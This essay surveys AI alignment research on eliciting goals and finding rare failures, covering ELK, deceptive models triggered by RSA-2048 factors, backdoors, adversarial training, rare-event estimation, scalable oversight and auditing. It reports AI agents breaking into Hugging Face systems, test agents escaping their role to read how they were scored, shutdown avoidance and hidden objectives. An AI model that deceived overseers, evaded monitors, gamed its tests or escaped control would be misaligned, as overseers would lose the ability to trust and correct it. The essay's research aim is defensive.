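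But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses would also pass this test. It would fail later, when the system used a trick that humans don't understand, such as corrupting the camera's memory through some unfamiliar property of transistors. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics so that she can stage and label more tricks. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may discover useful facts more easily than any assistant can explain them, which would leave some tricks that the operator still couldn't stage or label.

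These counterexamples come from a search for a method that works in the worst case, so they show how a remedy could fail without showing that it usually would. Having the operator label the scenes seems well worthwhile for systems whose tricks people can still understand and stage.

### How much AI assistance improves people's judgement

Recent experiments give some idea of what AI assistance achieves on ordinary factual questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, with 71.3 per cent accuracy compared with the AI's 60.5 per cent. Assigning those sentences to people and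 the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

AI help with the difficult sentences raised accuracy further, to 91.3 per cent, but only when raters saw just the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

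*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measures how much people's accuracy improved when they saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. This kind of help is therefore less reliable when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer would most need it.

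Debate is meant to counter bad advice by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and 100 pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

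The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above guessing. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote did better, at 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Unlike in the vault case, the researchers in these experiments also knew the right answers and could tell whether help was working. Debate would reveal the fake diamond only if one debater knew about it, argued honestly and could make the judge understand the trick.

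### Answers that change with the question

Even when people know all the facts, their answers about what they want can depend on the wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, and only 22 per cent chose it.

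Suppose a system is trying to decide between "avoid gambling with lives" and "take the gamble if the average result is the same". Either survey alone would look conclusive, since its margin of error is only about seven percentage points, but the two surveys support opposite answers. Asking more students would make the system more confident in whichever answer the wording favoured. Pooling the two groups gives 47 per cent, which looks like disagreement over values and hides the effect of the wording.

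Expertise may not help. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that wording and order affected professional philosophers' judgements about this problem and about runaway trolleys at least as much as they affected other academics' judgements. Making the philosophers pause to consider other descriptions of the case didn't reduce the effect.

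A generator can at least produce each query in several wordings and orders. The system can use an answer that stays the same across them, but if the answer flips, the question is unsettled and the system shouldn't count either answer as a preference. Carro and colleagues took a similar precaution by showing each debate in both orders.

People also disagree, as the crowd in the earlier preference-learning experiment did. Discussion can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a factual question, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 per cent of cases and corrected a wrong one in only 8.6 per cent. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. This suggests asking a varied group and recording each answer before any discussion. Questions of value may have no correct answer, and then somebody has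 to decide whose wishes count.

### What a system can learn from "neither" and "I don't know"

If the overseer can also answer "neither", a single reply can count against two rival goals at once. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 47.5 per cent to each of two candidate goals and 5 per cent to "something else". It puts the chance of a "neither" reply at 2 per cent if one of the candidates is right, and at 50 per cent if something else is. A single "neither" then raises the probability of "something else" from 5 to about 57 per cent, so the system should look for new hypotheses before asking more about the old ones.

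"I don't know" can mean several things, so the overseer should also give a reason. If she can't make out the picture, the generator needs correcting. If she can't tell whether the diamond is real, she needs more information about the vault. If she understands the situation but can't decide what she wants, more pictures won't help.

An overseer's "I don't know" is better than a guess, even if she gives no reason for it. Angluin and colleagues compare an overseer who sometimes says "I don't know" with one who sometimes gives a wrong answer. For some kinds of rule, the learner needs many more questions when the overseer gives wrong answers. Repeating a question doesn't help if the overseer always makes the same mistake about it, so the learner has to detect the error from the overseer's answers to related questions.

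In one version of Angluin and colleagues' model, the learner may classify the "I don't know" cases either way. That is reasonable for a blurry digit that could be a 5 or a 7, but dangerous for a plan whose safety the overseer can't judge, because the system could treat the plan as safe. Angluin and colleagues also describe a model by other researchers in which the learner has to reproduce the "don't know" answers as well as the yes and no answers. A system trained this way could avoid the "don't know" plans or ask for permission, though it would give up some harmless plans as a result.

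When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent, but only 27.6 per cent of the answers remained. Letting people say "I don't know" also doesn't help when they are confident but wrong, since an overseer looking at a convincing fake diamond has no reason to say it.

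## Testing for bad behaviour without constructing the situation

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking contest, is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses Paul Christiano's example of a system that does what people want until it sees those primes, then behaves badly. The system can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second by multiplying them, but its testers can't work out the pair.

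The goals "do what people want" and "do what people want until the primes appear" would produce the same behaviour in every test that anyone could run today. To tell them apart, testers would have to show the system a page of text with the two correct primes on it. Even testers who understood the system perfectly couldn't write that page, because nobody has found the primes. Made-up primes wouldn't work, because the system would multiply them and get the wrong product. But if somebody finds the real ones, every copy of the system could come across them.

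### Rare inputs and infeasible ones

Ordinary rarity is a matter of cost. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in n tests and will face m inputs of the same kind in use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, Hubinger calculates that the chance of at least one failure in use is

m / (m + n + 1).

If a million tests reveal no bad behaviour, the chance of at least one instance in later use is about 1 per cent over 10,000 uses, 50 per cent over a million and 99.9 per cent over a billion. Further tests that find no bad behaviour lower these chances.

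Running more tests barely raises the chance of entering one of the primes, because a random number of the right length has less than one chance in 10^300 of being either of them. The formula also stops applying once the primes are published, because it assumes that tests and uses involve the same kind of input, and thousands of people might then paste the primes into a conversation on the same day.

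Hubinger is mainly worried about a deceptive system, which behaves well during training to keep a different goal and looks for signs that training is over. The primes are an extreme example of such a sign. The date would be simpler, and testers could fake it if they also faked whatever else in the text reveals the real date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, would be worse for testers than the primes, since nobody knows whether a proof exists. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

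### Christiano's survey of the worst case

In 2018 Christiano surveyed techniques for ensuring that a system never fails catastrophically. He was most interested in malign failures, where a system uses its abilities for the wrong goal, rather than benign ones, where it is merely incompetent.

In adversarial training, the most familiar technique, an adversary searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the system trains on whatever the adversary finds. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th takes about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce some failures that the adversary never found.

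Verification means trying to prove that no input causes bad behaviour. A proof would cover every input, so nobody would have to search for the ones that might cause it. But proofs about large networks take a lot of computation, and they require a formal definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has for most of the behaviour people care about.

Transparency means looking inside the network. Christiano argues that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A system that would misbehave only on seeing the primes must therefore, in some sense, already check for them during training, even though it never finds them. Finding that check would expose the system without any need for the primes. He warns against repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal, since this could leave only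 the failures people don't understand.

### Describing a class of inputs

Christiano also suggested making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of producing one. The adversary could say "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" and leave the factors blank. Hubinger developed this idea into relaxed adversarial training. He calls the description a pseudo-input and writes it as a condition α that an input x either meets or doesn't. The training penalty is

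P(α(x)) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on x, given α(x)),

where x is an input that the model meets in deployment.

If one input in a million contains the primes, and the model misbehaves on 99 per cent of those, the penalty is 0.99 in a million, or about 990 failures in a billion uses. If one user in 100 is angry, and the model misbehaves towards an angry user one time in a billion, the penalty is about 100,000 times smaller, so the adversary should choose the primes.

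Multiplying by the first probability also deals with descriptions that no model could be safe against. Christiano had wanted to forbid such pseudo-inputs, for example "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger's version lets the adversary propose almost anything, because a class that rarely occurs adds little to the penalty. The penalty can still understate the danger. If the model has ten unrelated cues and each description covers only one, the largest product is about a tenth of the total risk.

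Most of the difficulty is now in estimating the second probability, which nobody can measure by running the model on examples. Hubinger would have a human overseer estimate it with the help of copies of the model and tools for reading its internals. He suggests this is possible because a condition the model can't recognize shouldn't affect whether it misbehaves. The overseer therefore needs to consider only conditions the model knows about, and the copies should know about those too.

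For this to work, the overseer would have to be able to read several things inside the model:

- what it knows about the world, including knowledge that doesn't show in its answers;
- which factors have the most influence on its decisions, and especially whether its good behaviour depends on some condition being true;
- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct;
- what it is optimizing for, if it works by searching through possible plans.

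No current tool comes close to reading all of this reliably in a large model. Hubinger points out that an overseer needs only a plausible suspicion to reject a bad model, and should start out suspicious of anything it can't read, but needs near certainty to approve a good one. Some competitive model must therefore be transparent enough to provide that certainty, which he considers the hardest condition to meet.

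Another problem is that the overseer is partly made of the model it is judging, and copies of a deceptive model might help to hide the deception. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that people already trust, which works only if the model can't learn to fool its predecessor between one check and the next. Even a model that the overseer correctly judges acceptable could become deceptive once it has more information or more time to think. Hubinger did not test his proposal on a trained model.

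### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training needs less understanding of the model. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An ordinary adversary changes the input and lets the activations follow. A latent adversary changes the activations directly:

minimize over θ the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, h(x) + δ) ].

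Here θ stands for the network's weights, h(x) for the activations at some layer, and δ for the change, whose size can't exceed ε. The adversary follows the gradient to find the δ that makes the model behave worst. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well even with this change.

Suppose one activation in Christiano's system is 1 when the primes are present and 0 when they aren't. The adversary can set it to 1 without factoring anything, see the bad behaviour and train against it. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that latent adversarial training can be effective even when a real input is hard to find. But a system might spread its check for the primes over the whole network in a tangled form, and then no small change to the activations would imitate the primes.

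Choosing the limit ε involves the same trade-off as choosing the weight on improbability in ReQueST. If ε is too small, the adversary can't reach the dangerous state, but if it is large, the adversary can produce states that no input would cause. For example, a model that can predict what a burglar will do must represent the burglar's plan somewhere, and a large enough change might turn that prediction into the model's own plan. Training against such a state would address a situation that can't happen, and might damage a useful ability.

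Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, change activations in order to measure a model instead of training it, and their method partly answers this objection. They collect a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones, then take the difference between the model's average activations on the two. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations makes harmful answers more common. They sample answers from this altered model and give each harmful answer x to a request c the weight

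p(x | c) / q(x | c),

where p is the probability of that answer under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. This is a form of importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. If the original model would give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one once in ten, a typical weight is 0.001. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and their weights average out over the 500 to the correct one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answer at all.

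The weights correct for the effect of altering the model, so an answer that only the altered model would give gets a weight near zero, however alarming it looks. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues found that results from 1,000 weighted samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method is 10 to 20 times more efficient overall.

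Their ordinary samples also show how much a single test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

The correction applies only to answers to an existing request. It can't show whether another request would put the original model into the altered state, so it doesn't help with the primes.

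### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

If a tester can run a model on only 10,000 inputs and sees no catastrophe, the true rate could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Low-probability estimation is the attempt to distinguish such rates. Wu and Hilton studied it at the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report on the diamond.

The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model's top prediction was a particular token (a word or piece of a word). Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true rates, and the tokens chosen had rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling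 to produce most of these events even once.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. They follow gradients to find inputs that make the token more likely, then weight the results as Angell and colleagues do. Using these methods is at least as hard as the adversary's search, because they have to find real inputs that cause the event.

Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't need such an input. It records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b, which turns 65,000 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Suppose the token appears only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual one time in 1,000. The recorded activations will contain about 65 examples of each but probably none of both together. The method will estimate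 a rate of one in a million, which is correct if the parts are independent but wrong if the unusual values never occur together, since the true rate is then zero.

Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than a simple bell-curve estimate. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true rate p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so a perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true rates of other tokens.

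Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true rates in real use. They propose a score that needs no such adjustment, even when a method returns zero. They also propose a new estimator that works in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly, then repeats with a stricter threshold. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the population, the estimated probability is one in a million.

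When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error in an audit for catastrophes. The new estimator also shares a problem with the latent adversary, because it moves through a fitted model of the activations and some of the states it counts may not correspond to any input.

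These experiments are a long way from Christiano's example, but the approach might still apply to it, because a probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an example is infeasible. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate that a random input has a one in 2^256 chance of producing it. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input a model could receive in deployment.

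A former researcher at the Center, writing in *Low Probability Estimation*, doubts that this would catch the system that waits for the primes. Any distribution people could write down today would give the correct primes an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be just as small, and training to reduce it would have no noticeable effect on the system. Relaxed adversarial training avoids this problem by taking the primes as given, but it works only if someone can interpret the model well enough to say what it would do.

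The former researcher also points out that many rare events depend on facts about the world that aren't in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, so the real rate could be many thousands of times higher. The former researcher is more hopeful about using simple estimates as a training signal, where the estimate only has to go down when the model gets safer.

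### Forecasting from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with test queries that people can write, then estimate how the model would behave on a much larger number of similar queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that seems harmless when tried once may still have a probability of one in 100,000. The highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern, rising as the number of queries grows.

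Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. A made-up example with a factor of 0.75 shows how a forecast works:

| One query in | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
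| 100 (measured) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.63% |

A developer might test 1,000 queries without seeing a bad answer, but could still expect that, out of 100,000 queries, the one most likely to produce a bad answer would do so about once every 160 times it was asked.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance about safety. Theirs were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst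 ones.

Jones and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to the question of goals. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a prompt would make the model prefer the bad answer, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. An error of that size is tolerable when the aim is to tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. The questions were artificial, though, and they warn that a model's choice between two written answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

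Their forecasts also assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind as the test. They didn't study what happens when the kind of query changes, and checked forecasts only for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. Angell and colleagues, who also forecast the risk on unseen queries, found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model with a gradual tendency to seek power under unusual prompts should show signs of it in the tail. The system that waits for the primes would show none, because its elicitation probability would stay near zero on every test query and jump when the primes appeared.

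### Which questions still need a concrete case

All of these methods begin with a definition of the behaviour to look for, whether it is a token, a judge's verdict or an overseer's idea of what is unacceptable. They measure how likely a system is to break a known rule, but can't be used to work out what the rule should be. A tester could instead define the rare event as a case where two goal hypotheses imply different actions. Estimating how often such cases occur wouldn't show which goal was right, but it could help the overseer decide whether to investigate. If the estimate were one in ten million, the overseer might leave the ambiguity unresolved, while one in 100 would justify a search for examples to ask about.

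A description of a situation is sometimes enough to decide how a system should behave in it. An overseer can say, without seeing the factors of RSA-2048, that a system should keep behaving well when they appear. The Army could have said what it wanted done with American tanks in sunshine without a picture of one. Descriptions fail when the answer depends on a detail that nobody thought to include. An overseer who hears only that the scale, the camera and the observer all register food will approve, and would need to examine the decoy sandwich itself to change her mind.

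It is harder to establish what a system will do from a description of a situation than by running it on a concrete case. If the system fails on a concrete case, other people can reproduce the failure. Running the case can also show whether an alarm raised by altering the system's activations was real. Without a concrete case, the evidence depends on the quality of the tools for reading the network or on assumptions about its rare behaviour. In the primes example, testers will have only that indirect evidence until somebody factors the number.

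## Whether the search needs the capabilities it is meant to guard against

Nobody can write down the prime factors of RSA-2048, but many other situations that would reveal a system's goal can be built, though with difficulty. Suppose a company has an AI agent run its computer network and wants to know whether the agent would still accept a shutdown if it could prevent one. The goals "do the job and accept a shutdown" and "do the job and avoid a shutdown whenever that would work" produce the same behaviour as long as the agent can't resist. To tell them apart, a tester has to create a situation where the agent would expect resistance to succeed. The agent may understand the network much better than the tester does, so she may need another AI system to design the situation, and she would then have to trust that system.

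Four premises turn this difficulty into a general argument against generating high-stakes situations safely:

1. The disagreements between goals that matter most arise where a system could do serious, irreversible harm.
2. To build such a situation convincingly, a generator has to model the plans open to the system there.
3. A generator that can model those plans could also carry them out.
4. The generator's own goal is as uncertain as the goal under test.

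If all four are true, people need a powerful system with a known goal before they can start the search, but they were supposed to use the search to find out which systems have the right goal.

### Learning from small cases

One way around this problem is to test low-stakes cases that have the same structure as the dangerous ones. An incident in July 2026 provides some support for this approach. Agents belonging to OpenAI coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) divides the incident into four kinds of behaviour: leaving files on shared systems without permission, asking other agents for help, telling them about security flaws, and using those flaws to reach outside systems. Some of these were not alarming by themselves, and the harm came from their combination over many thousands of runs.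 Slocum and colleagues built small, isolated copies of the conditions at each step and observed the same behaviours in publicly available models, so testers could have studied each behaviour without risking a real attack.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that this kind of evidence leaves the main problem unsolved. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, and any alignment they achieve there must still hold in very different conditions where its mistakes are not survivable.

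The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines that shift in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to "go rogue", for example by escaping human control. Testers can't check what the AI does with such a chance without running the risk, and they can't try again after a full loss of control. He breaks the task into four steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and check accurately that it does. They then rule out that it is faking good behaviour. Next, they make sure that it also follows instructions on dangerous inputs, and finally they give it instructions that forbid going rogue.

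To show that behaviour can carry over to a new situation on the first try, Carlsmith imagines testers who can never let their AI talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The AI can press a button to get extra computing power, which would help it with almost any task, but the testers want it never to do so. They can train it not to press the button in other conversations, while holding back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills for testing. If the AI doesn't press the button when it first meets each of these groups, the testers have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided the AI isn't deliberately misleading them.

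The inference works because one team's fans are much like another's. A real opportunity to seize power may not be as similar to any safe test. A person who is honest with small sums, for example, may not be honest with a fortune. Carlsmith accepts that safe tests may miss some of what matters, especially if the AI becomes more capable at the same time as it gains dangerous options. He therefore recommends increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no such options, and testing it again before it gets any. But fewer tests are safe as an AI's abilities grow. Even a conversation with a tester could be dangerous if the AI were a good enough manipulator.

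An AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. Researchers had found that a language model tuned to write flawed code also began to call itself a Nazi, which suggests that good behaviours might spread from one area to another too. On their book's website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares welcome this as minor good news about relatively weak AIs that have not yet reached dangerous levels of capability.

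More small cases can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how informative small cases are. They are most useful when a large harm is made up of ordinary steps, as at Hugging Face, and least useful when the opportunity to cause the harm might itself change what a system does.

### Describing a situation and faking one

People often describe abilities they don't have. Christiano and colleagues described a thief who replaces a diamond and deceives every camera, which presumably none of them could do. A description like theirs may be enough to ask an overseer what she wants, even if the writer doesn't know how the trick works. The second premise applies mainly when the situation has to convince the system under test.

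Recognizing a bad plan can also be easier than devising one. Someone who couldn't plan a bank robbery may still see that a proposed tunnel ends in the vault. An overseer could therefore evaluate plans from a generator more inventive than she is, at least until the plans depend on something she doesn't understand.

The same advantage helps a system trying to recognize a fake. Carlsmith calls staged opportunities "fake rogue options" and notes that some may be much harder to create than to detect, even if both sides are equally intelligent. If the dangerous situation is one in which somebody has cured cancer, testers would need a fake account of the cure that survives close checking, while the system would need to find only one mistake. Carlsmith suggests that testers might instead alter the system's internal picture of the world, which would be more like causing a hallucination. He doesn't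 think anyone should count on either method.

Even when no deception is necessary, someone has to think of the situation to test. Slocum and colleagues point out that standard alignment tests don't measure most of the behaviours behind the Hugging Face incident, and that safety researchers hadn't marked those behaviours as especially worrying. Few people had thought to test whether agents would leave each other notes, though imagining it takes no superhuman insight.

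### Planning without acting

The third premise conflates three abilities: describing an outcome, such as an agent copying itself to an outside computer; working out steps that would actually bring it about; and taking those steps, which a generator can do only if somebody has given it the means. A crime novelist may be good at describing crimes but very bad at planning or committing them.

Developers can have the generator only write text, on a computer with no outside connection, so that it can't attack anything directly. The generator may not need a working plan either. For example, an auditor model that makes up the results of its target's actions can report that a password was accepted without being able to obtain one. But a target with more knowledge of computers may detect that the step shouldn't have worked, so the generator may need more realistic plans for stronger targets.

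Realistic plans are risky even if they are only written down, because someone else can follow them and persuasive text can influence its readers. A convincing environment may also have to contain real software. In the environments that Slocum and colleagues built by hand, the agents being tested sometimes got out of their assigned role, obtained the test's source code and read how it scored them.

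The third premise is therefore only partly right. A system that can work out a realistic plan probably has much of the skill to carry it out, but its developers can deny it the opportunity by withholding the tools.

### Generators that people have already checked

A generator doesn't always have a goal that could be wrong. ACCEL, the program that searched for mazes with high regret, made random edits and kept the useful ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also argue that such adversaries should improve as AI does. More capable systems should be better at finding or creating the rare situations where an agent goes wrong, so the protection would improve as the danger grows.

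That is an expectation about future systems, and it depends on more than capability. Random edits can move cheese around a maze, but inventing a crisis in a company's network would probably require a trained adversary. Its training examples might fit both "find the situations with the most regret" and "find situations that score well on our estimate of regret". A more capable adversary would then be better at pursuing whichever of these goals it had learned.

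The usual alternative is to use a weaker system that people already trust. Carlsmith suggests making up for its weakness by running many copies, giving them more time or splitting the work into small tasks. He doubts that these methods will always be enough, and asks whether a giant team of average online workers could ever evaluate research in string theory.

Few studies have directly measured how weak auditors perform against strong targets. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, excluded such pairings from their main design because, they argued, a weaker auditor can't reliably probe a stronger model. In eight Norwegian scenarios, they found that stronger auditors gave lower safety scores to both safe and unsafe models, so a team with only a weak auditor could have overestimated how safe a model was. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts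 of AI Safety Research* (2026) also reports that, across nine models, more capable ones tended to be better auditors, but warns against treating this relationship as causal.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, come closest to measuring the gap. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest opponent were 400 Elo points ahead, a lead that in chess means winning about ten games in eleven.

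| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues expect the estimated success rates to fall further for stronger opponents. The games involved role-play, and no overseer had to invent a revealing situation, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a weak generator would do.

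Slocum and colleagues tested an auditor exactly as strong as its target, by using the same model, GLM 5.2, for both. They gave the auditor a general description of each of the four behaviours from the Hugging Face incident, and it managed to bring about all four. Some took far more attempts than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

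1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An auditor needs about 160 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of success if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and about 16,000 if each has a 0.01 per cent chance. For the hardest behaviour, asking other agents for help, the computation required fell by a factor of 2.2 when another copy of the model reviewed earlier attempts and proposed new ideas.

Computing power can thus partly replace greater ability, if p isn't zero and someone has described what to look for. The auditor also shared whatever goal its target had, so the fourth premise fully applied. This did little harm here, because people had chosen the behaviours and could read every scenario. If the generator had also chosen what to look for, reading its scenarios would have been a much weaker check.

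### The revealing case that never appears

A person who reads 1,000 generated situations can reject those that are unrealistic, trivial or misleading, but she learns nothing about situations the generator left out. If it left out the only situation where two goals conflict, the system may still have the wrong goal even if every situation she reads is excellent.

A generator can leave out a case because it didn't come up with the case, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it has a goal that the case would expose. All three causes may produce the same list of harmless-looking situations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could cause serious trouble without being dishonest. They could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and everybody would then be confident that a misaligned system was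 safe.

Researchers can measure omission by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic later gave AI agents the same challenge and had another agent look for ten planted behaviours. The largest test is *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess.

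| What auditors had to find | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| The same | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| The same | Many AI agents with combined findings | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | An agent holding hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 |
| *AuditBench* behaviours | An agent that could only chat | 35.5% of attempts |
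| The same | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The *AuditBench* figures rest on lenient scoring, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much newer than its targets, so it probably didn't miss behaviours because the targets were more intelligent. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Nobody knows which method would produce models most like a naturally misaligned one, so developers can't use these rates to estimate what share of real flaws an audit will miss.

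Agents do much better when they know what to look for. When Anthropic named a behaviour and had an agent build a test for it, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis about a model is easy but finding the right one is hard.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. The agent that could only chat rarely discovered this, because it rarely presented itself as an Anthropic researcher. Another tool had the target model write the user's side of the conversation. Because of the target's training, these invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the targets.

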